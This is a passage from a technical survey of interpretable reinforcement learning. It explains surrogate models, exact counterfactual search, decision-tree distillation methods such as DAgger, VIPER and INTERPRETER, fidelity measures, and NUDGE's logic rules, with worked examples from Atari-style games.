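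Sieusahai and Guzdial also checked whether their surrogate was right for the wrong reasons, using an ensemble of 100 trees instead of a single tree. They found the sprites that mattered most to the surrogate's prediction and swapped in values from other states to change the prediction as much as possible. They made these altered states without using the network, then gave them to the network as input. The network changed its action in 72 per cent of cases on average, with a range from 41 per cent in Asterix to 95 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man.

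This suggests that the network and the surrogate rely on some of the same sprites. However, Sieusahai and Guzdial did not swap unimportant sprites for comparison, and a network may change its action just because an image is unusual. They also did not test whether people could understand the trees, and they warned that an inaccurate explanation can still increase trust.

Local surrogates cover only the surroundings of one state, which makes a close match easier to achieve with a small model. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, build trees that forecast what an agent will do next. Unlike in a decision tree, each node is an action, and each path is a possible sequence of future actions. Their method works as follows:

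1. It makes many copies of the current state and applies the network's chosen action to each in a simulator. Chance events lead the copies to different new states.
2. It groups the new states by the action the network prefers there. To keep the tree small, it can merge a rare group into another whose action the network rates almost as highly.
3. It repeats this for each group, recording how likely each path is and how much reward the network expects.

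In one test, the agent chose the order in which cities started vaccinating during a simulated epidemic. The tree showed that the agent favored starting with cities where many people were still susceptible and a vaccine had time to work, rather than the most heavily infected cities.

Mern and colleagues also used the trees to control the agent. The network still chose each action, but only from those on the tree's branches. Over 100 starting situations, the average score fell by 1.6 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for a policy based on LIME. This restriction guarantees that the agent follows one of the forecast paths, but a network playing freely could still leave the tree. The method also needs a simulator. In a simple grid world, the trees generally worked better when chance played a smaller part.

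### Exact search without a surrogate

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, avoid mismatches by querying the network directly. Starting from one state, their method finds the robustness region, a connected set of similar states in which the agent takes the same action. It also finds the minimal counterfactuals, the smallest changes to the state that alter the action.

The user first describes states by named factors. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical factors, plus one for every categorical factor that differs. Moving a taxi by one cell is a change of size one, and so is giving its passenger a different destination. The search checks the network's action in every state one step away from the start. If the action is unchanged, the state joins the region and the search continues to its neighbours. If the action is different, the search records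 a counterfactual and goes no further in that direction. Because the search visits nearer states first, it can't miss a smaller change that would have altered the action.

Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on Taxi, a game with a five-by-five grid and 500 states, using DQN agents at different stages of training. In one state, where the taxi was in the same cell as its passenger, the trained agent correctly picked them up. Its robustness region contained just three states, which differed only in the destination, so moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. In another state, where the taxi had to drive south to reach its passenger, the fully trained agent's region had 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north there, and its region contained only that state. Region size alone therefore doesn't measure quality, because a pickup should depend on exact positions,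 while a driving direction often should not.

The method avoids Rudin's dilemma because it doesn't try to replace the network. An exact statement about how the network acts in 125 states is true of the network, even though it isn't enough to play the whole game. The search can also separate cues that always occur together in play. In an object-list version of Pong, it could move the enemy paddle without moving the ball, which should reveal an agent that follows the paddle. The drawback is that the search considers some states that can never occur in the game. In Taxi, only 404 of the 500 states are reachable.

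Exact search is feasible when states consist of a few discrete factors, the policy always picks the same action in the same state, and the region is small. The work grows quickly with the size of the region. For the Pong agent that receives twelve numbers, there are about 85,000 states within distance 5, 40 million within distance 10 and 63 billion within distance 20, assuming each number can go up or down in whole steps and ignoring the limits of the screen. A shortened version of the search stops at the distance of the nearest counterfactual, which helps if a small change alters the action. With raw pixels as factors, the search might find that one grey value matters, which would explain little.

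### When the surrogate starts to play

Suppose a set of rules for the game Getout makes the agent jump whenever an enemy is within 10 units. The rules match a network on 98 per cent of the decisions in its recorded games, and an enemy is that close in 5 per cent of those decisions. The developers first use the rules as a surrogate to explain the network, and later switch off the network and let the rules play.

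While the network chooses the moves, the rules don't guarantee that the agent always jumps when an enemy is close. If all the mismatches fell in those dangerous states, the network would fail to jump in two out of five of them. If the rules choose the moves instead, the guarantee holds. Bastani and colleagues proved such guarantees for their trees, including that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong. The proof does not cover the network that guided the tree's training, and it would have to be redone if the game's rules changed.

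Evidence of the network's playing strength does not carry over to the rules either. In an episode of 500 decisions, a 2 per cent mismatch means about ten different decisions, any of which could lead to a state that the network never reached. *ReShap* (2026) fits its surrogates to the states that the network visits. This makes sense for describing the network, but a surrogate that plays may reach states it was not fitted to. Developers therefore have to measure the rules' own return. *ORCAID* assesses how well its rules solve the task separately from how closely they follow the network.

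When a network is playing, "it jumped because the enemy was close" is a hypothesis that testers can check by moving the enemy and leaving everything else unchanged. The same explanation follows directly from the text of the rules when they choose the moves instead. Letting the rules play adds no evidence about the network's reasons, so they may still give the wrong explanation of a game that the network lost last week. Deleting a shortcut from the rules repairs the agent only if the rules are playing.

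*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) extracts rules to explain a trained PPO agent, then edits them to replace it, keeping only the edits that raise the return. Edits that correct the agent's mistakes can make the rules play better than the agent, but they also make the rules a less accurate description of it. Developers who want to both explain the agent and improve on it need to keep the original and edited rules and test them separately.

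## Decision-tree copies and how their fidelity is measured

A decision tree copied from a network can serve as a surrogate for the network or replace it. Either way, developers have to choose which states to train the tree on and how to count its mistakes. If they choose poorly, the tree can match the network on nearly every recorded move and still lose the game.

### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

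Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of distillation. The trained network, called the teacher, plays episodes while a program records each state and the action the teacher chose. A tree-learning algorithm, usually CART (classification and regression trees), then fits a tree to these pairs. CART starts with all the recorded states in one group and searches for the single test, such as "enemy_x < 40", that best separates states with different actions. It splits the group by that test and repeats the search in each smaller group until the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf gets the most common action among its states.

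The tree is trained only on states that the teacher reaches, so its errors can compound when it plays by itself, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the tree differs from the teacher in a fraction ε of the teacher's states, and an episode lasts T steps. One wrong move can lead to a position the teacher would never have reached, where the tree has no examples to draw on and is likely to make another mistake. There are T chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes can grow to as much as T²ε. With T = 500 and ε = 0.0001, that is 25 mistakes per episode, compared with 0.05 if no mistake led to another. Most games don't reach this worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the episode's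 length.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed:

1. The teacher plays some episodes, and the program fits a first copy to them, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The copy plays, and the program records the states it reaches.
3. The program looks up which action the teacher would take in each of those states.
4. It adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new copy to the whole collection.
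5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keeps the copy that does best in a final test.

If an early copy gets stuck in a corner, the next one trains on examples of how to get out. With enough rounds, the best copy's total loss exceeds the teacher's by at most about uTε. Here ε is the lowest error rate that any tree of the permitted kind could achieve on the states collected over all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T, but if a mistake ends the game, u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than before. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods on both a racing game, where the teacher was a person, and Super Mario Bros., where it was a planning program.

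A much larger comparison also supports DAgger. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled existing networks into about 40,000 smaller policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

### Agreement and lost value

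Fidelity has two common measures. The agreement rate is the share of a stated set of states in which the copy takes the same action as the teacher. Value lost measures how much each difference matters. If the copy takes action a in state s, the value lost is V(s) − Q(s,a), where V(s) is the teacher's expected return from s and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the copy makes this one move and the teacher makes all later ones.

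Value lost, unlike the agreement rate, can be converted exactly into a difference in score. Bastani and colleagues show that when the copy plays an episode, the expected sum of the value lost at every step equals the difference between the teacher's expected return and the copy's.

In this example with invented numbers, two trees copy the same Getout agent, whose game lasts 100 decisions and earns 12 points. In 95 of the decisions, no enemy is near, and the worst available action only wastes time, which loses 0.1 points. In the other five, an enemy is close and the agent has to jump. Walking right instead loses the game, with Q(s, jump) = 12 and Q(s, right) = 2. The first of these five is decision 20.

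| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Where it differs from the teacher | 5 harmless decisions | the 5 decisions with an enemy close |
| Agreement on the teacher's states | 95% | 95% |
| Value lost when the tree plays | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 10 |
| Return | 11.5 | 2 |

Tree B loses its 10 points only once, because the game ends at decision 20. Measuring agreement on the states that tree B itself reaches would not reveal the problem either, because the tree agrees with the teacher in 19 of those 20 decisions, which is again 95 per cent.

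Ranking two copies by agreement can even put the worse one first. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a game in which the agent starts in the middle of a row of squares. A prize of T points lies just below the second square from the left end, and a prize worth a fraction of a point less lies at the right end. The teacher walks left and steps down to the larger prize. A copy that always moves left differs from the teacher in only one square, but it walks past the prize and gets nothing. A copy that always moves right differs at nearly every step and gets almost T points.

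### How VIPER weights the states

VIPER, the method behind Bastani and colleagues' trees, makes CART give more weight to states where a mistake could do more harm. Each state's weight is V(s) − min Q(s,a), the value lost by taking the worst available action. VIPER runs the same loop as DAgger, but before fitting each tree it draws a new training set from the collected states, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight. In the invented example, the weight is 10 with an enemy close and 0.1 otherwise. The dangerous decisions make up 5 per cent of the teacher's game but 84 per cent of the resampled training set, so a small tree will probably test the enemy's distance first. Q-DAgger, the general version of the method, multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the weight and can also train other kinds of policy.

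In Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten episodes each and produced a 769-node tree that averaged 21 points, the maximum, over 50 games. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to VIPER's accuracy in critical states. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but shows that they are not the best possible for their size.

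Kohler and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage on the standard Atari version of Pong in 2024. For a given number of nodes, trees trained with and without the weights played about equally well. One explanation they offer is that their teacher, a PPO agent, does not estimate Q(s,a). They followed Bastani and colleagues' advice for such cases and used the logarithm of each action's probability instead. These logarithms reflect how strongly the network prefers one action to another, but a network can have a strong preference even when the choice matters little, and the weights then emphasize the wrong states. The 2025 comparison fits this explanation. Kohler and colleagues used Q-DAgger there only with teachers that estimate Q(s,a), and it was the best of the three methods on Atari games.

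DAgger and VIPER both need a teacher that can supply an action for any new state. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) instead uses a fixed set of recordings to distil the teacher into a linear formula. The training objective rewards the copy for matching the teacher's action probabilities everywhere, and also for choosing actions with a high advantage. A simple formula can't imitate everything a network does, so it should get the actions that matter most right. In the paper's motivating example, whether a trading agent buys makes little difference at most moments, but most of the profit depends on copying the right action at the few moments when the price moves sharply.

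### Which states count

A reported fidelity of 98 per cent means little unless readers know which states were tested. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) examine what such a figure guarantees. Their networks steer five simulated drones to targets on a grid, where they must avoid colliding. The decision trees agreed with the networks on 97.9 per cent of 20,000 decisions held back from training. These trees used features the researchers designed by hand, such as distances to targets and neighbours. With only the networks' raw inputs, agreement was 78.2 per cent.

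They aimed to prove that collisions are rare when the trees fly the drones, then extend the result to the networks. In the worst case, every disagreement between tree and network causes a collision. An episode has up to 200 steps with a 2.1 per cent chance of disagreement at each, so the bound adds 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 to the probability of a collision. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound gives no guarantee about the networks.

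Farooq and Iqbal therefore examined where the trees and networks disagreed. About 68 per cent of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas and only 7 per cent when another drone was within two squares. They also ran the networks for 10,000 episodes. The predicted probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent for the trees, and the measured figure for the networks was 0.2 per cent. The prediction for reaching all the targets was less accurate, at 43.8 per cent for the trees against a measured 48.2 per cent for the networks. Separate testing of the networks was needed to show that trees with 97.9 per cent agreement gave a good estimate of collisions but a noticeably less accurate one of target completion.

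Other recent work treats agreement as secondary. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) records how well a tree matches its teacher on a balancing task, but judges the tree mainly by whether it keeps its balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive episodes. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shrink distilled trees by removing the nodes that the policy visits least. Some rarely visited nodes were crucial for the return, so their method replays the game after each round of pruning and undoes any cut that lowers the return too much. Losing such a node would barely change the agreement rate, because few test states pass through it.

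Testing can miss rare states in which a tree fails. Bastani and colleagues' 31-node tree for the toy version of Pong played perfectly in testing, as did the network it was trained to copy. When they tried to prove that the tree never loses, the proof software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not fail there, so distillation had introduced the fault. They fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, and the proof then succeeded.

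### INTERPRETER: from network to Python program

INTERPRETER is the system with which Kohler and colleagues produced the editable Pong program. It combines DAgger with oblique tests and a strict limit on size:

1. **Masking.** It removes features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the two paddles in Pong, and merges actions that have the same effect. In Seaquest, this reduces 172 features to 54.
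2. **Oblique tests.** It adds the difference between every pair of remaining features, so that CART can use these differences in its tests. Seaquest's 54 features have 1,431 such differences. Without masking there would be 14,706, and in the experiments the computer ran out of memory.
3. **Imitation.** It runs ten rounds of DAgger with 10,000 game steps each, using VIPER's weights if the teacher supplies action values. CART fits a tree with a fixed maximum number of leaves in each round, and the tree with the best return wins.
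4. **Conversion.** It rewrites the tree as nested if-else statements in Python and merges redundant branches.

The whole process takes a few minutes on one ordinary processor. Kohler and colleagues tested it on eight Atari games with PPO teachers and OCAtari's object lists. Programs with 64 nodes, about half of them leaves, matched or beat the teacher on six games. In Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, 16 nodes could be enough. The oblique tests were essential, because ordinary trees did not come close to the teachers' scores even with many nodes.

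Kohler and colleagues describe the scores on the other two games as comparable to the teacher's, but they also report that no program with up to 64 nodes matched the teacher in Tennis, where players change ends and a good move at the top of the court can be a bad one at the bottom. They beat a single 64-node program by distilling two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and adding a test that picks between them, although a person had to notice that the game splits in two. On simulated robots, INTERPRETER matched its teachers for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed for Hopper and Walker2d, which have to stay upright while they move.

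A short program can still be hard to understand. Because INTERPRETER subtracts every feature from every other, its Seaquest program includes a test on a shark's height minus a submarine's earlier horizontal position. A reader can do this subtraction by hand, so the test does not hurt simulatability much, but it does not correspond to any idea a player would have about the game.

### Two edits

According to Seaquest's manual, the player should rescue divers, but the game rewards the agent only for shooting enemies, not for picking up divers. The teacher and its copy therefore both collected divers without bringing them to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added a line at the start of a 32-node program to make the submarine go up when it has a diver on board. The share of cases in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent. The new line overrides everything below it,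 including the tests that deal with sharks, and the rescue rate does not show how many points the agent loses as a result.

The Pong program scored 15.5 and used the enemy's height in one of its six tests:

```python
if Enemy.y <= 0.25:
    return "LEFT"
else:
    return "RIGHT"
```

In Atari Pong, "LEFT" moves the paddle down and "RIGHT" moves it up. The test applies when the ball is towards the enemy's side of the screen. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. Without retraining, the edited program did as well as before in normal Pong and kept its score in LazyEnemy, where the enemy stands still after returning the ball.

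### How well other copies play

INTERPRETER's results are better than most. In the 2025 comparison, the copies nearly always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but on Atari games and simulated robots they did worse on average, even with the best distillation method. On the Atari games, trees tended to do better than linear formulas and small networks.

Ringer and Tokic distilled ten published networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, based on the 2024 procedure. Some of the average returns were:

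| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar (drive an underpowered car up a hill) | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (make a two-legged robot run) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (make a two-legged robot walk) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

For HalfCheetah, Ringer and Tokic's tree reached only 56 per cent of the network's return, although Kohler and colleagues had reported that a tree with far fewer nodes matched the network. The gap could be because the two teams used different versions of the simulation, or because Ringer and Tokic may not have used oblique tests, which they do not mention.

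The LunarLander tree scored higher than the network it was trained to copy. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. Such a tree is a good replacement for the network, but it scores higher because it acts differently, so it must describe the network poorly in some states that matter.

Distillation can also fail completely on the same task. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) reports that a LunarLander network scored 256, while trees distilled from it scored −197 and −150 with maximum depths of 5 and 8, respectively. In CartPole, the same method lost only 54 and 24 of 500 points at the same depth limits.

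### Equal fidelity, different reasons

Even if a distilled tree matches its teacher network on 99 per cent of decisions and scores as many points, it may base those decisions on different features. For example, if a Pong network follows the enemy paddle, a tree that follows the closely correlated ball can have almost the same agreement rate and value lost as a tree that follows the paddle. CART picks whichever test separates the recorded actions slightly better, and small chance variations in the data can determine which test that is.

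More data from the same game doesn't solve the problem. DAgger adds states the teacher would never have reached, but the enemy follows the ball in those states too. VIPER's weights change how often each state appears in the training set but don't separate the two heights within any state.

A decision tree can play well while basing its moves on different information than its teacher used, and the Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues may be an example. The tree's inputs described only the ball and the agent's own paddle, while its teacher, a DQN agent, played from pixels that also showed the enemy. The performance of later DQN agents trained on Pong collapsed when the enemy stopped following the ball, which suggests they relied on its position. If the teacher did too, the tree gave the wrong explanation of the teacher's moves despite its perfect score.

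A case from outside games gives firmer evidence that a copy can match its teacher's decisions without following the same rule, because here the teacher's rule is known. Kohler and colleagues distilled a person's policy for fertilising maize in a crop simulator. The person followed a fixed calendar, applying 27 units of fertiliser after 39 days, 35 after 45 days and 54 after 80 days. INTERPRETER's program reproduced every decision, but it chooses between the two larger doses by subtracting the plants' biomass from a measure of nitrogen. Biomass can stand in for the date because plants get heavier as the days pass. In a year of unusually slow growth, the program and the calendar could give different doses. An agricultural expert confirmed that the features the program relies on make sense for growing maize, but neither this approval nor the full agreement revealed that the person was following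 a calendar.

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that using named objects instead of pixels does not help either. Their program COMET searches for short equations that describe how a game's memory changes from one frame to the next. In Pong, the enemy moves down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. COMET instead produced an equation that sets the enemy's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed. The search favours simple equations that fit, and this one is simpler than the true rule and holds in the vast majority of frames. Dillies and colleagues propose changing the ball's speed directly in memory and checking whether the enemy's movement changes with it.

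The same approach works for a distilled tree. Testers have to create states in which the two cues point in opposite directions, then compare the copy with the teacher there:

| | Normal Pong | Enemy stops following the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Network that follows the enemy | wins | loses |
| Copy that follows the enemy | wins | loses |
| Copy that follows the ball | wins | wins |

The copy in the last row plays better but is a worse explanation. An agreement rate measured in the altered game would reveal this, but one measured in normal Pong would not.

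A copy that shares its teacher's reasons for acting also shares the bad ones. The tree that exposed the Pong shortcut was made with VIPER, and it lost to an invisible enemy just as the pixel-based networks did. VIPER's guarantee compares a tree's return with its teacher's in the game they trained on, where the shortcut does not lower the return. Weighting states by what is at stake therefore gives no protection against it. Reproducing the fault is a success for a surrogate, which is meant to show what the network does, but a tree that replaces the network needs to be edited before anyone relies on it in a changed game.

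### Rules that apply only in some states

The agreement rate suits decision trees better than logic rules because a tree always gives an action, while a rule may not. If the rule "jump if an enemy is close" were counted as wrong whenever the enemy is far away, its agreement rate would be very low even if it were always right when it applied. If only the states where a rule applies were counted, a rule that applied once and happened to be right would score 100 per cent.

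Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, use a pair of measures for such rules in chess. Coverage is the share of test positions in which a rule applies. Divergence measures how far its moves are, on average, from the moves actually played in those positions:

divergence = average over covered positions of Σ σ(a′|s) · d(s, a, a′)

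Here a is the move the player made in position s, σ(a′|s) is the probability that the rule assigns to move a′, and d is the distance between the two moves, which the researchers measure with a chess engine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule applies in 20 of 100 positions, so its coverage is 20 per cent. In one of those 20 positions, it assigns probability 0.5 to the player's own move, at distance 0, and 0.5 to another move, at distance 1. That position contributes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the average.

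Like value lost, divergence penalizes a nearly equivalent move less than a blunder. But it measures distance from the player's move, so a rule that chooses a much better move than a weak player did also has a high divergence. Divergence is therefore a sensible measure of how well a rule describes the player, but a misleading measure of how well the rule plays.

The rules in the study take the form of chess tactics, such as the fork, which recommends moving a piece to a square from which it attacks two enemy pieces at once. The learning program, a modified version of a system called Popper, was given 1,297 position-move pairs from online games between beginners. It searched for rules that produce many of the moves the beginners made and few of those they did not make, and discarded rules that never applied or matched too few examples. The rules were therefore learned from people rather than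 a neural network, but the same measures would work for rules copied from a network.

On 100 further positions, the learned rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did, as measured with the engine Stockfish 14. This is modest evidence, since random play is a weak baseline in chess. Krishnan and colleagues also measured distances with Maia-1600, a network trained to play like a human, but claim the improvement only for Stockfish. They present coverage, accuracy and divergence as histograms across all the rules, without figures for individual rules. The divergence of a rule with 5 per cent coverage is based on only five of the 100 test positions.

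## Logic rules learned with a neural agent as guide

A program that learns decision trees chooses thresholds for a fixed list of features, whereas one that learns logic rules has to choose which predicates to put in a rule and which objects each predicate refers to. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the length of the rule. NUDGE, the system that learned the Getout rule "jump if an enemy is close", uses a trained network to decide which combinations to try.

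### Too many candidate rules

Jiang and Luo trained NUDGE's main predecessor on small puzzles in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their system builds on ∂ILP, a method for learning rules from examples, which Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette introduced in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017). ∂ILP first writes out every rule that fits a template. The template fixes how many objects the head refers to, how many extra variables the body may contain, and whether the body may use invented predicates, which are helper concepts that the program defines for itself. It then gives each rule a weight. Facts have values between 0 and 1, as in NUDGE, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the conclusions, and the program can train the weights like those of a neural network.

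In one puzzle, the agent has to take apart a column of four blocks. The rules had an average return of 0.937, and a small neural network had 0.940, the best possible. When Jiang and Luo swapped the top two blocks, the rules still averaged 0.936, but the network fell to −0.940. With seven blocks, the rules averaged 0.868 and the network −0.980. The network had trained from a single starting position and apparently memorised one route.

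In another task, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it downwards. The wind probably took the agent to more positions during training, which should help the network. On a grid of the same size, the network beat the rules from all three new starting positions, scoring 0.919 against 0.834 from one of them. It still failed on larger grids.

Jiang and Luo's rules are readable, but not always easy to understand. For stacking blocks, the agent learned to move a single block from the floor onto a column at least two blocks high. According to Jiang and Luo, one of the four helper predicates behind this rule has no meaningful interpretation. The rules also don't specify a move when all blocks are on the floor, which is how the training game starts, so the agent has to begin with random moves.

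The bigger problem is the number of candidate rules. Suppose a game has five predicates that each relate two objects, and a rule may use three variables. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 possible atoms, which can form 990 different bodies of two atoms, 14,190 of three and 148,995 of four. Most of the rules that NUDGE later learned for Getout have four-atom bodies. Evans and Grefenstette name memory use as the major limitation of ∂ILP. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space* (2022) gave ∂ILP exactly the number of templates each task required in its experiments, because with more it would have run out of memory on many tasks. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) avoids a long list of candidates by attaching weights to predicates instead of whole rules.

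### How NUDGE searches for rules

NUDGE keeps the weighted rules but considers far fewer of them. It needs a list of objects, predicates written by people, and a teacher, which in the experiments was a PPO agent. It then works as follows:

1. It grounds the predicates, which turns the object list into facts with values between 0 and 1.
2. It starts with a very general rule for each action, such as "jump if there is an enemy", which the researchers supply.
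3. It makes longer rules by adding one atom at a time. A list of declarations limits which predicates it may add and how often.
4. It scores each new rule by comparing its actions with the teacher's, keeps the best few and extends only those in the next round.
5. It gives the rules it has kept random weights, lets them play, and adjusts the weights to increase the return.

If the program keeps three rules per round and each can be extended in ten ways, it scores 30 rules each round, so the work grows linearly with rule length instead of exponentially. An action can have several rules, such as one for going right to reach the key and another for going right to reach the door.

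The score in step 4 is

score(R) = (1/N) · Σ π_teacher(s) · π_R(s)

where the sum runs over recorded states s. π_teacher(s) is the teacher's list of action probabilities, and π_R(s) is the list from a policy whose only rule is R. The product multiplies the two probabilities of each action and adds up the results, so it is large when both policies favour the same action. N measures how often the rule's conditions hold, added up over all the recorded states. Delfosse and colleagues divide by N to keep very general rules from scoring too well.

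NUDGE computes π_R(s) by giving each action a score and applying a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Getout has four actions. If a jump rule fully applies, jumping scores 1 and the others 0, which gives jumping a probability of 0.475 and each other action 0.175. If the rule doesn't apply, each action gets a probability of 0.25.

Suppose a teacher jumps in the five recorded states where an enemy is close and walks right in the other 95. Three candidate rules for jumping would then score:

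| Condition for jumping | Applies in | Sum | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is an enemy | all 100 states | 19.0 | 100 | 0.19 |
| An enemy is close | the 5 states where the teacher jumps | 26.1 | 5 | 5.2 |
| A rare coincidence | 1 state, where the teacher walks right | 24.9 | 1 | 24.9 |

Dividing by N ranks the correct rule well above the overly general one, but it also ranks a useless rule first. A state where a rule doesn't apply still adds 0.25 to the sum and nothing to N. The formula as printed therefore favours rules whose conditions are rarely met, even when they don't match the teacher's behaviour. Training can later reduce the weight of such a rule, but by then the rule may have displaced a better one from the search.

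### One Getout state in numbers

An overview figure in the NUDGE paper gives most of the values for one state. "An enemy is close" has a value of 0.93, and "the agent does not have the key" has a value of 0.89. The values for identifying the agent, the enemy and the key are 0.99 each, and the value for identifying the door is 0.96. Suppose also that the values are 0.95 each for the key and the door being to the right, and 0.11 for the agent having the key.

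NUDGE applies a rule by multiplying together the values of the rule's conditions and its weight. This method, called differentiable forward reasoning, derives conclusions from facts as ordinary logic does, but uses smooth arithmetic so that it can be trained.

| Rule | Conditions | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right to the key | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Go right to the door | 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.11 × 0.95 = 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
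| Jump | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.93 = 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Two rules recommend going right, so NUDGE combines their results with a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum:

τ · log(e^(0.81/τ) + e^(0.10/τ))

With a small τ such as 0.01, this comes to 0.81. NUDGE uses the same formula when a rule fits several objects, so with five enemies, the jump rule's result depends almost entirely on the closest one.

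The softmax then turns scores of 0.81 for right, 0.59 for jump and 0 for the other two actions into probabilities of 37, 30, 16.5 and 16.5 per cent, so this agent would walk left or stand still a third of the time. The paper's figure instead shows 95 per cent for right and 5 per cent for jump. The appendix describes no step that enlarges the scores before the softmax, and without one no action can exceed 47.5 per cent. Multiplying the scores by ten first would give 90 per cent for right and 10 per cent for jump. The figure may be only an illustration, since it shows 0.32 for the jump rule where the formulas give 0.59. Predicting how often the agent takes each action requires knowing whether it enlarges the scores before the softmax, and by how much.

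The weights also come from a softmax. NUDGE has a fixed number of slots, five in Getout, and in each slot it divides a total weight of 1 among all the candidate rules, of which Getout had ten. Training tends to concentrate each slot's weight on one rule. A neural critic estimates V, and after each move NUDGE computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If V is 10 before a move and 12 after it, and the reward is 0, then δ = 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 1.88. The move was better than expected, so NUDGE shifts weight towards the rules that supported it. The teacher's choices no longer matter at this stage, although NUDGE can start with the teacher's critic. The critic remains unreadable, but it does not choose moves and is not used after training.

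### How well the rules play

Delfosse and colleagues compared NUDGE with agents that use the same rules with every weight fixed at 1. The human averages come from Sha and colleagues.

| Game | Random play | Weights fixed at 1 | NUDGE | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getout | −22.5 | 11.6 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Threefish | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

NUDGE scored at or above the human average in Getout and Loot but far below it in Threefish. During training, it earned higher returns than PPO in Threefish, earned steadier returns in Getout and improved faster in Loot. PPO needed 5 million training steps in Loot, while NUDGE needed 800,000, not counting the steps used to train NUDGE's teacher.

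The researchers also tested whether the teacher's guidance helps. Without it, the program kept every rule it generated (5 in Getout, 30 in Threefish and 40 in Loot). These agents did worse than both PPO and NUDGE, even though the smallest version of NUDGE had only 5, 6 and 8 rules. Guidance evidently leads to better rules in these games, but the experiment tested the search on at most 40 candidates, far fewer than the thousands that make template methods run out of memory.

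The results for altered games, with no retraining, favour the rules even more:

| Change | Random play | PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getout: larger world, five enemies | −22.5 | −20.9 | 3.6 |
| Loot: chests in other colours | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Threefish: colour decides which fish to eat | −0.6 | −0.4 | 3.6 |

The three changes test different things. Getout is the clearest case of rules carrying over to a harder game, because the jump rule applies to any enemy, although the return fell by 14 points. In Loot, the learned rules don't use colour, so new colours could hardly affect them. In Threefish, the researchers edited the rules by hand, replacing the predicate for "bigger" with one for "same colour". The result shows how easy the rules are to repair, but the researchers made no comparable adjustment to PPO.

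Delfosse and colleagues also report results for two Atari games, using rules supplied by an expert. In Asterix, NUDGE scored 6,259, compared with 235 for random play and 124.5 for DQN. The DQN score comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which reports scores under two conditions. When each game began at a point taken from a human expert's play, DQN scored 124.5 and random play 164.5. When games began normally, after up to 30 idle moves, DQN scored 6,012 and random play 210. The second condition is probably closer to NUDGE's test, since the random scores are similar. By that comparison, NUDGE roughly equals DQN instead of scoring fifty times as high, and an improved version of DQN, called Double DQN, scored 15,150. In Freeway, NUDGE scored 21.4, which is below DQN's score under either condition (25.8 and 30.3).

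### Interpretable and explainable

Delfosse and colleagues call a policy interpretable if people can read it as a set of rules. They call it explainable if it can also show how much each fact mattered to the choice in a particular state.

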